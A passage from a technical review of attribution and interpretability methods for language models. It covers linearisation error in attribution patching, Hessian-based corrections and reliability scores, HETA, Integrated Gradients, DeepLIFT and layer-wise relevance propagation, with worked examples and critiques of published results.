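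*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) gives a related formula in two forms. One uses the slopes and curvatures of the layers at a particular input. The other uses the maximum of each over all inputs, so it holds everywhere but may multiply values that never occur together. The first form is tighter, but it covers only one point, and removing a token requires a limit along the entire path.

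No one seems to have published a guaranteed bound on the linearisation error of a complete language model. Zhang and Wang's cubic bound and reliability score for internal activations are instead based on curvature measured at one input.

### Linear regions in ReLU networks

For piecewise-linear networks, a certificate can avoid curvature altogether. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, calculate how far an input can move before the network's linear formula might change. The formula stays the same until a ReLU switches on or off. Within the current region, each neuron's pre-activation $z_j$ is a linear function of the input, so the distance to the nearest boundary is

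$$r = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|}.$$

For any displacement shorter than $r$, the first-order estimate is exact.

The earlier example $f = \max(3a + 4b,\ 20)$ has a kink where $3a + 4b - 20 = 0$. At the embedding $(3, 4)$ this expression equals 5 and its gradient has length 5, so $r = 1$. Zeroing the embedding is a step of length 5, so the certificate does not cover it.

A step outside the region may produce only a small error, because a neuron with little influence on the output may barely change the slope. But that neuron counts as much as any other in the formula for $r$. In a large network, the nearest boundary may therefore be very close even if the output is almost linear over a much longer distance. Lee and colleagues address this by training networks to have larger linear regions.

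Whether such regions could cover a token change depends on how $r$ compares with the distance between two words' embeddings. No published work appears to measure both for the same language model. The comparison would not apply to a transformer, because softmax attention and normalisation are not piecewise linear. Replacing every activation function with a ReLU would still not produce regions in which the whole network is exactly linear.

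## Estimating and correcting the error with second derivatives

A guaranteed bound requires a limit on the network's curvature along the whole path, but the half-Hessian term, which is half the quadratic form $\delta^\top H\delta$, requires only the curvature at the original input. Adding it to the first-order estimate gives a second-order estimate:

$$\hat\Delta^{(2)} = g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

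The main tests of this correction concern internal activations. A separate method, HETA, scores input tokens with second derivatives, but it uses them differently.

### Two backward passes

The Hessian for one embedding with 2,000 coordinates has four million entries, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. An ordinary backward pass gives the gradient $g$. If the software keeps a record of that calculation, it can differentiate the result again. With $\delta$ held constant, the single number $g^\top\delta$ has the gradient

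$$\nabla\big(g^\top\delta\big) = H\delta,$$

so a second backward pass gives the Hessian-vector product. The dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ is the quadratic form.

The earlier output $f = 3a + 4b + (a-4)^2$ has gradient $(3 + 2(a-4),\ 4)$. Zeroing the embedding $(4, -3)$ is the displacement $\delta = (-4, 3)$, so $g^\top\delta = -8(a-4)$, which is 0 at the embedding. The gradient of this expression is $(-8, 0)$, and half its dot product with $\delta$ is 16. Adding this correction to the first-order estimate of 0 gives the true effect, 16. The correction is always exact when the curvature is constant.

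Zhang and Wang apply the correction to attribution patching of attention heads, neurons, feed-forward layer outputs and residual-stream vectors. They obtain each activation's displacement by changing a word in the prompt, but they do not score the input tokens themselves in any experiment. On Pythia-410M, scoring all components took 0.8 seconds per prompt with attribution patching and 2.2 seconds with the corrected version.

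### The reliability score and the cubic remainder

The size of the correction relative to the estimate indicates how far to trust the estimate. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|},$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the first-order estimate. A score near zero suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. Despite the name, a high score marks an unreliable estimate.

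The correction leaves out the way the Hessian changes along the path. If the Hessian at a fraction $u$ of the path differs from its starting value by at most $L\,u\,\|\delta\|$, the remaining error is at most

$$\int_0^1 (1-u)\, L\,u\,\|\delta\|^3\, du = \tfrac16\, L\,\|\delta\|^3.$$

This also bounds the error in the reliability score $\tilde R$. The score differs from the relative error of the first-order estimate, $|E|/|\hat\Delta|$, by at most $\alpha\tilde R$, where $\alpha = L\|\delta\|^3 / (3\,|\delta^\top H\delta|)$.

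The theorem holds for the true $L$, which cannot be read directly from a transformer, so Zhang and Wang estimated it for each attention head from Hessian-vector products at the start, middle and end of the path. The resulting limit exceeded the actual remaining error for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, typically by factors of 3.4 and 7.6 respectively. The failures do not contradict the theorem, because three sample points give only a lower bound on $L$. In GPT-2 they were concentrated in the first layer, where the median estimate of $L$ was 0.065, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle layers. This suggests the limit may also be unreliable for input embeddings, which enter the network just before that layer. The check is also of little use for screening, because evaluating the Hessian at the end of the path requires running the network with the patch in place,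 and that run already gives the true effect.

For the saturated function $4\,\sigma(s)$ and a step from 4 to 0, the first-order estimate is −0.283 and the correction is −0.545. The score $\tilde R$ is therefore 1.9, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. The actual relative error is 5.8, three times the score. With $L$ estimated from the three points, $\alpha$ is 3.1, and the theorem allows any relative error up to about 8.

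For the step from 0 to 4, the first-order estimate is more than double the true effect. The score still suggests a perfect estimate, because the half-Hessian term is zero and so the score is zero too. Zhang and Wang advise using the cubic limit when the quadratic form is zero, but an analyst who sees only a low score has no reason to do so. The same problem occurs when the quadratic form is small but not zero.

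### Correcting in several steps

A long step can be broken into $K$ shorter ones. The multi-step method moves the activation a fraction $1/K$ of the way, recomputes the gradient and the Hessian-vector product there, and repeats until it reaches the end:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[ \frac{1}{K}\, g_k^\top \delta + \frac{1}{2K^2}\, \delta^\top H_k\, \delta \right],$$

where $g_k$ and $H_k$ are the gradient and Hessian after a fraction $k/K$ of the path. Each short step has a remainder of at most $\tfrac16 L(\|\delta\|/K)^3$, and there are $K$ of them, so the total is at most $L\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$. Doubling the number of steps cuts this limit to a quarter.

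| Method | 4 to 0: estimate | Remaining error | 0 to 4: estimate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | −0.283 | −1.645 | 4.000 | −2.072 |
| One corrected step | −0.827 | −1.101 | 4.000 | −2.072 |
| Two corrected steps | −1.757 | −0.171 | 2.200 | −0.272 |
| Four corrected steps | −1.915 | −0.013 | 1.964 | −0.036 |

One corrected step reduces the error by a third when the token is removed, but doesn't reduce it when the token is added. Two steps reduce the error greatly in both cases because the second step starts at $s = 2$, where the function is strongly curved.

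### Results for attention heads

Zhang and Wang report these average errors for the five heads with the largest true effects, again as percentages of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | First-order | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, object recipient | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, object recipient | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B, object recipient | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 |
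| Llama-3.1-8B, object recipient | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, object recipient | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| GPT-2, greater number | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 |
| Pythia-410M, greater number | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, greater number | 7.41 | 0.62 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater number | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 |
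| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

Five steps of the correction removed more than 80% of the error in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B on the task of identifying who receives an object. The striking result for Gemma-2-2B on the number task calls for caution because, according to a note to the same table, the task requires each two-digit number to be a single token, but Gemma splits these numbers into separate tokens.

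On the facts task, five steps removed only 8% of the error in Llama and 6% in Gemma-2-9B. If curvature along the path causes the error, more steps should help, but going from one step to five changed the Gemma-2-9B figure by only 0.04 points. This supports the earlier suspicion that the measured intervention on this task differs from the one in the calculation. If so, derivatives of any order would not eliminate the error.

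Pythia-410M on the object task is the only case where a single corrected step increased the error, which more than doubled. The displacements there are so long that the curvature at the start is a poor guide to the rest of the path. Splitting the step removed this increase, but the error levelled off at about 18%, with little improvement beyond ten steps. A remainder that shrank with $1/K^2$ would have kept falling towards zero, so something else presumably accounts for most of the remaining error.

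The correction reduces error more on average across all heads than across the five largest. In four models, a single corrected step cut the median relative error across all heads and prompts from 4–7% to about 1%, a reduction of 72–90%. For the five largest heads, the reduction was 4–62% on the tasks where one step helped, excluding the doubtful Gemma row. The typical head has a small displacement and a nearly linear effect, so its error is easier to correct than that of the heads that matter most to an explanation.

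The correction also changed the ranking of heads less than the sizes of their estimated effects. Kendall's $\tau$ rose by at most 0.015, with the gains near the top of the list. In GPT-2 on the number task, the share of the true top five heads that appeared in the estimated top five rose from 70.1% to 72.5% with one step and 83.2% with five. The head that detects repeated tokens, whose true rank is seventh, moved from 27th under attribution patching to 12th. Its estimated effect rose from 0.174 to 0.404, still little more than half the true value of 0.765.

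The figures most relevant to input tokens are those for the whole residual-stream vector at a position, since a token's embedding is that vector before the first layer. The median first-order error for this vector was 45% in Pythia-410M and 42% in GPT-2, roughly ten times the error for single heads. One corrected step reduced both to about 14%. The samples are small, but they confirm that larger activations have larger errors and suggest that second derivatives could help reduce those errors.

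The type of replacement matters less. When Zhang and Wang set head outputs to zero instead of swapping in values from another prompt, the second-derivative correction reduced the median error from 13.2% to 2.2% in GPT-2 on the object task and from 19.2% to 4.1% in Gemma-2-2B on facts. Zeroing an input embedding is a harder test, because the half-Hessian term misses almost all of the change when a vector shrinks to zero before a normalisation layer.

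### How well the score detects bad estimates

Zhang and Wang tested whether the reliability score could pick out estimates with a relative error above 50%. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the AUC was 0.70.

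The same paper also reports AUCs above 0.97. The researchers obtained these by sorting components into quarters, once by the length of the displacement and once by the size of the true effect, and calculating the AUC within each quarter. These high values hold in every model for the upper three quarters, so the failures are mostly in the lowest one. A component with almost no effect can have a relative error above 50% because the error is divided by a number close to zero. The score for such a component also divides by an estimate close to zero. Calculating the AUC within quarters also excludes all comparisons between components with tiny effects and those with large effects, which are included in the pooled AUC.

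An analyst can sort components by displacement length before patching anything, so the higher figure has some practical meaning. Sorting by true effect requires the measurements the score is supposed to replace.

In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components and caught 89% of the bad estimates. Of the flagged components, 36% had bad estimates. These figures imply that a yes-or-no test at that threshold would have an AUC of about 0.79, higher than the 0.70 for the full ranking. The score therefore works better as a filter than as a measure of how bad each estimate is.

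### Curvature of one layer and of the whole network

According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error comes from the network after the patched component rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. For a neuron with pre-activation $z$ and activation function $h$, they compared the local curvature $h''(z)$ with the curvature of the model's output with respect to $z$. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three families of models, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. They conclude that single-layer fixes, including those in AtP\*, are structurally incomplete.

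The comparison is not quite fair to local fixes. Write $M$ for the model's output and $a = h(z)$ for the neuron's value after its activation function. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\, h''(z) + \frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial a^2}\, h'(z)^2.$$

The local curvature's effect on the output is multiplied by $\partial M/\partial a$, the neuron's influence on the output, which varies in size and sign between neurons. Zhang and Wang's local correction, $\tfrac12 h''(z)\delta^2$, omits this factor, so its failure is little evidence that a correctly scaled version would also fail.

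Their results suggest that the activation function causes most of the error for neurons. Patching a neuron just before or just after its activation function is the same intervention, so the true effect is the same. The first-order estimates differ only because patching before the function requires linearising it. In Pythia-410M the median error was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it, and in Pythia-2.8B it was 35.4% and 6.2%. Computing the activation function exactly therefore removed more error than the network-level correction, which left 11.7% and 15.6%.

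A test in the last layer of Pythia-410M supports the same conclusion. The first-order error for a raw logit was still 33% there, although only the final normalisation and a linear map follow the layer, and one neuron barely alters the normalisation.

For attention heads, Zhang and Wang patch the head's output, which comes after its softmax, so the remaining nonlinearity is all in later layers. On Pythia-410M, the median error for heads was 4.4% with plain attribution patching, 2.9% with their own implementation of AtP\*, and 1.0% with the second-order correction. AtP\* was designed for a different use, since it recomputes the softmax for changes to queries and keys, which come before the softmax.

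Neither an exact calculation of one layer nor a Hessian-vector product is enough alone for an input token, whose displacement is long and passes through every layer. The exact calculation works for a step of any length but leaves the other layers linear, while the Hessian-vector product covers every layer but is accurate only near the starting point.

### What the correction costs

A second derivative is worth computing only if it takes less compute than the ablation it replaces. For a single component or input token it takes more, because the correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes, while one forward pass with the change in place gives the exact effect. Several corrected steps take several times as much. The correction can therefore save compute only when it treats many components at once.

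The first-order estimate allows this, because a single gradient serves every component. The second-order term is harder. Write $G_{ij} = \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$ for the curvature between components $i$ and $j$, scaled by their displacements. Correcting component $i$ requires $\tfrac12 G_{ii}$, and finding it exactly takes a separate Hessian-vector product for each component. Zhang and Wang describe a faster procedure, which computes one product for all displacements together and reads off each component's share. That share is

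$$\tfrac12 \sum_j G_{ij},$$

which also contains half of every interaction with the other components.

In the earlier example $f = ab$, the first-order estimate of −1 is exactly right for removing either token alone. The shared product adds 0.5 to each estimate, which makes both wrong, but the corrected estimates sum to −1, the true effect of removing both tokens together. The shared product is therefore suitable for estimating a joint removal, although one forward pass would also give that answer, but not for ranking single components.

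It is unclear which procedure produced each reported result. The timing of 2.2 seconds for all components matches the shared product, but the accuracy tables give the number of backward passes per head. By that count, five corrected steps take ten passes, as many as the Integrated Gradients runs. The researchers call those runs infeasible for an 8-billion-parameter model, at about 25 days of computing on one graphics card. Real patching of the same heads would take one forward pass per head.

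The selective version of the method computes the reliability score for all components, corrects those above a threshold $\tau$ and leaves the rest uncorrected. Zhang and Wang prove that the error in the sum of all the single effects is then at most $\tau$ times the summed size of the unflagged estimates, plus the cubic remainders. On GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the benefit for what they count as 28% of the computation. A related problem is that the numerator of the score is the absolute value of the correction, so computing the score already gives the correction, and leaving it out for unflagged components saves no work. Selection is useful only for choosing which components to estimate in several steps, and patching those components directly would take less work and leave no error.

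Random numbers offer a way to estimate many diagonal terms at once. Zhang and colleagues, whose Guided-AP method corrects estimates from a few real patches, tried this under the name ProbeCal. They multiply each displacement by a random sign $z_i = \pm1$, compute one product for all of them, and multiply each component's share by its sign again:

$$z_i \sum_j G_{ij}\, z_j = G_{ii} + \sum_{j\neq i} G_{ij}\, z_i z_j.$$

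The interaction terms are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they average to zero over many random draws. For $f = ab$, each draw gives +1 or −1, and the average is the correct value, 0. The noise grows with the squared interactions, so strongly interacting components need more draws.

Over many factual prompts, the curvature correction reduced the measured error in attention heads' average effects by 46%, compared with at least 75% for the correction learned from real patches. Part of the shortfall comes from the remainder, which curvature at the starting point does not capture. On the object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the curvature correction reduced the error, while the learned correction increased it.

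The same idea might work for input tokens in very long prompts, where a few random draws could replace thousands of separate products, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Their comparison on neurons in Gemma-2-9B favours real measurements anyway, since Guided-AP had a lower error than both the selective and the multi-step corrections at the settings they tried.

### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians, which Zhang and Wang credit to Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), also uses second derivatives along a path, but its purpose is to measure interactions between features. It applies Integrated Gradients twice, the second time to the scores from the first. The result contains a second-derivative term weighted by $\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each run from 0 to 1. If the curvature is constant, this term equals

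$$\delta^\top H\delta \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta \; d\alpha\, d\beta = \tfrac14\, \delta^\top H\delta,$$

only half of what the first-order estimate needs. Zhang and Wang also give the weight as an integral equal to one third in one passage, which does not match the quarter they use elsewhere.

The original method includes the missing quarter. Applying Integrated Gradients twice also produces a term with averaged first derivatives, which equals $g^\top\delta + \tfrac14\delta^\top H\delta$ when curvature is constant. The two terms add up to the exact effect. The shortfall appears when someone adds only the second-derivative term to the gradient at the starting point.

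In the tests on attention heads, Integrated Hessians had a larger error than five corrected steps on all nine tasks where both were run, by 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points. For GPT-2 on the object task, the error was 10.15% with Integrated Hessians and 2.97% with five corrected steps. These results are fair evidence against using Integrated Hessians as a correction, but not against using it to find interactions.

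### HETA

HETA scores input tokens. Pramanik and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as a remedy for methods that rely on linear approximations. The score for token $i$ combines three quantities:

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i \left( \beta S_i + \gamma I_i \right).$$

The gate $M_i$ follows attention backwards from the predicted position through the layers, weights it by the size of the value vectors it carries, and scales the results to sum to one. A token with no path to the prediction gets a score of zero. The information term $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the predicted distributions with and without the token. The curvature term is

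$$S_i = \frac1m \sum_{k=1}^m \big\| H_{ii}\, r_k \big\|_1,$$

where $H_{ii}$ is the token's own block of the Hessian of the target's log-probability, and each $r_k$ is a vector of random signs. In the main experiments $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.5.

HETA's curvature term $S_i$ cannot correct a first-order estimate, because the formula contains no such estimate and $S_i$ does not depend on the displacement. $S_i$ is also never negative, while the error of a linear estimate can be positive or negative. For example, $f = \tfrac12(a^2 - b^2)$ has zero gradient at the origin. The true effects of the displacements $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are ½, −½ and 0, and half the quadratic form gives each one exactly. HETA's curvature term is 2 for all three. For a linear output, the term is zero even when the token has a large effect.

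The term also depends on the scale of the embedding. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the next layer's input weights by ten leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it divides $S_i$ by 100 without changing $I_i$, which shifts the balance between them. The formula that Pramanik and colleagues implement uses only each token's own block of the Hessian, although they say that the curvature term captures interactions. A different definition in their appendix sums over the whole row, including interactions with other tokens.

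HETA's information term already requires masking each token and running the network again. Each run also gives the exact change in the target's log-probability, so HETA doesn't need curvature to estimate the effect of ablating a single token. Curvature could still be useful for measuring other properties of a token, such as how sharply the prediction depends on its exact embedding.

HETA beats competing methods on the published benchmarks, but its lead ranges from wide to almost none depending on the metric. One pair of metrics, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, perturbs tokens in proportion to their scores and measures how far the output distribution shifts. On a test of long-range word associations with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, HETA's Soft-NC was 10.3 and the best competing method's was 2.05. In more familiar deletion tests on the same model and data, the area over the deletion curve was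 0.60 for HETA, 0.59 for the next best method and 0.52 for Integrated Gradients.

A third benchmark joins an irrelevant story to a passage that answers a science question. Its metric is the share of the attribution score that falls on the annotated evidence minus the share that falls on the story. This difference cannot exceed 1, because the two shares add up to at most 1. The paper reports values of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and above 2 for several other methods, so these values cannot come from the definition it gives.

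An intervention test by Pramanik and colleagues is more relevant to linearisation error. They replaced tokens' contributions to the residual stream (internal activations) and compared the resulting fall in log-probability with each method's ranking. In GPT-J, the rank correlation was 0.78 for HETA and 0.41 for plain token gradients. One would expect this gap, because HETA's score includes real masking and the gradient score does not. The test did not include a version of HETA without curvature, so we cannot tell from it whether the Hessian contributed.

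The ablations of HETA's own parts address that question more directly:

| Version | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | Evidence minus story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 9.78 | 2.31 | 4.70 |
| Gate only | 3.12 | 1.52 | 2.21 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 | 1.45 | 2.97 |
| Masking (KL) only | 2.23 | 1.21 | 2.74 |
| Curvature and masking, no gate | 4.31 | 1.84 | 1.68 |
| Curvature and masking, equal weights | 3.89 | 1.76 | 1.54 |

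Giving every token the same weight multiplies all the scores by one constant, so the last two rows should agree on any measure that ignores overall scale. A separate robustness test uses only the ranks of the scores, which this constant doesn't change, yet it gives 0.68 for one version and 0.61 for the other. Small differences elsewhere in these tables should therefore count for little.

In further tests averaged over four models, removing only the curvature term lowered the score for finding annotated answer spans from 0.81 to 0.72. Removing the masking term lowered it to 0.69 and removing the gate lowered it to 0.64, so curvature mattered least of the three. Replacing curvature with the squared gradient lowered the area over the deletion curve from 0.61 to 0.52. If these figures are sound, the Hessian carries some information about importance that the gradient and the masked runs miss,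 though they do not show that the Hessian reduces linearisation error.

The reported running times are hard to reconcile with the method. Full HETA took 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens with GPT-J on one graphics card. Masking each token in turn would require about 512,000 runs of the network, or more than 1,100 per second, even before computing any Hessian-vector products. An approximation that keeps only the 64 strongest directions of curvature cut the time to 330 seconds, with a small loss in the deletion score, from 0.61 to 0.59.

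## Methods that replace the local derivative

A second-order correction keeps the gradient at the original input and adds a curvature term. Other methods replace that gradient with an average of gradients along a path, or with the result of a backward pass that uses different slopes for some layers. In many of these methods, the token scores always add up to a known total, but a token's score may not predict the effect of removing only that token.

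### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of a saturated function can be zero even when the input has changed the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x,\ 0)$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Their method, Integrated Gradients, instead averages the gradient along the path from a baseline, such as a sequence of zero vectors, to the input.

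The formula follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let every token move at once, with displacement $\delta_t$ for token $t$, and let $\varphi(u)$ be the output after a fraction $u$ of the path. The total change is the integral of the slope, and the chain rule splits the slope into one term per token:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 \varphi'(u)\,du = \sum_t A_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f(x+u\delta)\,du.$$

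$A_t$ is token $t$'s share of the change. Sundararajan and colleagues follow the path in the opposite direction, from the baseline to the input, so their score is $-A_t$, and a positive score means the token raises the output. The scores sum to the total change, a property they call completeness.

If only token $t$ changes, the sum has a single term, and $A_t$ equals the true effect of changing it. On a smooth path, a few gradients approximate the integral well. For example, we can split the step from $s = 4$ to $s = 0$ in the saturated function $4\,\sigma(s)$ into two equal halves. The slopes at their midpoints are 0.181 at $s = 3$ and 0.786 at $s = 1$. Multiplying the average slope by −4 gives −1.934, compared with a true effect of −1.928 and a first-order estimate of −0.283.

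For a single token, ablation is still simpler than Integrated Gradients, which saves compute only when one path is used to score many tokens. In that case, completeness determines only the sum of the scores. The table gives an example with two tokens and a baseline of zero, with all values expressed as changes on removal.

| Output | Input | Removing each alone | Removing both | Shares $A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
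| $ab$ | (1, 1) | −1 and −1 | −1 | −0.5 and −0.5 |
| $4\min(1,\ a+b)$ | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | −4 | −2 and −2 |
| $\min(a, b)$ | (1, 3) | −1 and −1 | −1 | −1 and 0 |

Except for $a$ in the last row, no token's share equals the effect of removing that token alone. No complete method could do better on all three, because the separate effects do not add up to the joint one. In the second row, Integrated Gradients gives credit to the redundant tokens that single-token ablation and the local gradient both miss.

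The third example comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values. Shapley values give each variable half the credit, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. They also argue that the straight path is the natural choice because it is the only path that always treats interchangeable variables alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness under other sets of axioms. These results help in choosing among ways to divide a total, but a token's share still need not equal the effect of removing it.

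### The path to an empty sentence

Integrated Gradients follows a straight path between zero vectors and the input, which for a language model passes through inputs unlike any text. Liu and colleagues compared the method with their Semantic Scope on a sentence in which "Columbia" had the highest influence on the prediction "liberal". Integrated Gradients gave early tokens so much weight that it obscured the influence of "Columbia".

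To find out why integrating gradients along a path from zero to the full embeddings gave worse attributions than Semantic Scope, Liu and colleagues plotted every token's gradient norm at several points on the path. At the full embeddings, the norms match Semantic Scope by definition. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often had the highest norms. Near zero, the gradients were large and attention sinks dominated. Liu and colleagues conclude that these unnatural inputs dominate the integral. The method also takes about 20 times as much compute as Semantic Scope.

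The diagnosis is plausible, but the way Liu and colleagues combine the gradients may contribute to the problem. In a scale-invariant network, even a very large gradient has a dot product of zero with the embedding, so it adds nothing to the token's share. Liu and colleagues take the norm of the coordinate-wise product instead of the dot product, as they do for input times gradient, so these large gradients can raise the score, and the scores no longer sum to the total change.

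A coarse grid of points causes a different error when the output changes mostly near zero, as in the earlier example of shrinking a vector ahead of a normalisation layer. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues uses 20 points, at 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the embedding. In that example, this grid gives an estimated change of about 0.005, when the true change is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number of gradient calls at 20 to 300, but even 300 evenly spaced points would sample the steepest part of this path only once or twice. An analyst can detect the error by comparing the sum of the shares with the actual difference in output, unless they have already replaced the shares with norms.

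### Paths closer to real text

Several methods still use a path but avoid intermediate points far from any real word's embedding. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021), by Sanyal and Ren, replaces the straight line with points at or near the embeddings of real words. The paper reports better results than Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods on several language models and datasets. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), by Sinha Roy and Kundu, uses a different rule for choosing the intermediate points. On sentiment classification and question answering, it beat existing methods on almost all of the three measures used, which included comprehensiveness. These tests assess only which input tokens a method selects.

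*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) argues that a path through real words can still change the meaning of the sentence. Its method moves one token at a time and keeps the others fixed. If the model has a mask token, the method uses it as the baseline, because such a model learned to handle masked words in training.

Integrating the gradient along a path that changes only one token avoids the ambiguity about how to divide a total among tokens. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral equals the effect of replacing that token with the mask, which can be measured directly. For a 500-token prompt with 20 points per path, integration needs 10,000 forward and backward passes. Replacing each token in turn takes 501 forward passes, including one for the original prompt, and gives the same totals without integration error. The path is therefore useful only for dividing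 a token's effect among the coordinates of its embedding.

Researchers have used similar paths for internal activations. *EAP-GP* (2025) estimates the importance of edges between components and replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the gradients to avoid saturated regions. Its tests measure how faithfully a small circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Here are its results for circuits that keep 0.8% of the edges, compared with plain edge attribution patching and a version that uses Integrated Gradients.

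| Task | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 44.0% | 74.9% | 83.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 90.2% | 93.7% | 96.2% |

The advantage shrinks as circuits get larger. With 2.4% of the edges, the straight path did slightly better on subject–verb agreement, 99.0% against 98.6%. These figures are consistent with the plain gradient missing important edges because of saturation, but they measure the whole circuit rather than the error for each edge.

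### DeepLIFT

A path method evaluates the whole network at many points. DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, runs the network on the input and on a chosen reference, then does a single backward pass. At each nonlinearity it replaces the derivative with a finite difference. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the Rescale rule, under which a function $h$ with pre-activation $z$ and reference value $z'$ has the slope

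$$m = \frac{h(z) - h(z')}{z - z'}.$$

For $4\,\sigma(s)$ with $s = 4$ and a reference of 0, the slope is $1.928/4 = 0.482$. Multiplying it by the displacement of −4 gives the exact effect. In a larger network, the contributions sum to the output's difference from the reference, a property usually called summation-to-delta (*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, 2021). This is the same property as completeness, so DeepLIFT also gives the exact effect when the reference differs from the input in only one token, although running the model on that reference already gives this effect.

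DeepLIFT scores also depend on how a function is written. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1 - b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1) - b)$ are equal whenever $b$ is not negative. With $a = 3$, $b = 1$ and a reference of zero, both output 1. In the first form, the pre-activation rises from −1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so the slope is ½ and the contributions of $a$ and $b$ are 1.5 and −0.5. In the second, the inner ReLU has a slope of ⅔ and the outer one a slope of 1, so the contributions are 2 and −1.

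Sundararajan and colleagues say that such methods violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. They attribute this to the chain rule failing for finite differences. The inequality they give to show this is an equality for a chain of single numbers, because the middle difference cancels. The problem arises when several inputs feed into one nonlinearity, as $a$ and $b$ do here. Integrated Gradients and real ablations depend only on the function, so they satisfy implementation invariance.

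### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not need a reference input. It starts with the output value, called its relevance, and passes it back through the network. In a linear layer, input $i$ receives from each output $j$ a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the rules are meant to conserve relevance, so that each layer's contributions add up to the prediction logit. For a linear network, each input's relevance is the amount by which the output would fall if that input were set to zero.

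An efficient implementation of LRP is much like that of a Jacobian score. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP as input times gradient in one backward pass, with modified Jacobians at the nonlinear layers. Most of the modifications hold some factor constant during the backward pass. The following table gives the main rules that *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists for transformers, and the change for which each rule is exact.

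| Operation | What the backward pass holds constant | Exact when |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The denominator | The input goes to zero |
| GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$ | The factor $\Phi(z)$ | $z$ goes to zero |
| Attention | The attention weights | Only value vectors change |
| Gate product, $pq$ | Half of the product | $p$ and $q$ both go to zero |

The GELU rule is a finite difference. Since GELU is zero at zero, $\Phi(z)$ is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point. The rule can therefore be exact for setting the input to zero but poor for other changes. For the earlier neuron that moves from 2 to −3, the rule predicts a fall of 4.89 and the gradient predicts 5.43, but the true fall is 1.96. When the neuron moves from −3 to 2, the rule predicts a rise of 0.007, but the true rise is 1.96.

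### AttnLRP and the softmax

Holding attention weights constant gives no credit to a token that directs attention elsewhere. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance through the weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out AttnLRP's rules and compares it with CP-LRP, an earlier version that holds the weights constant.

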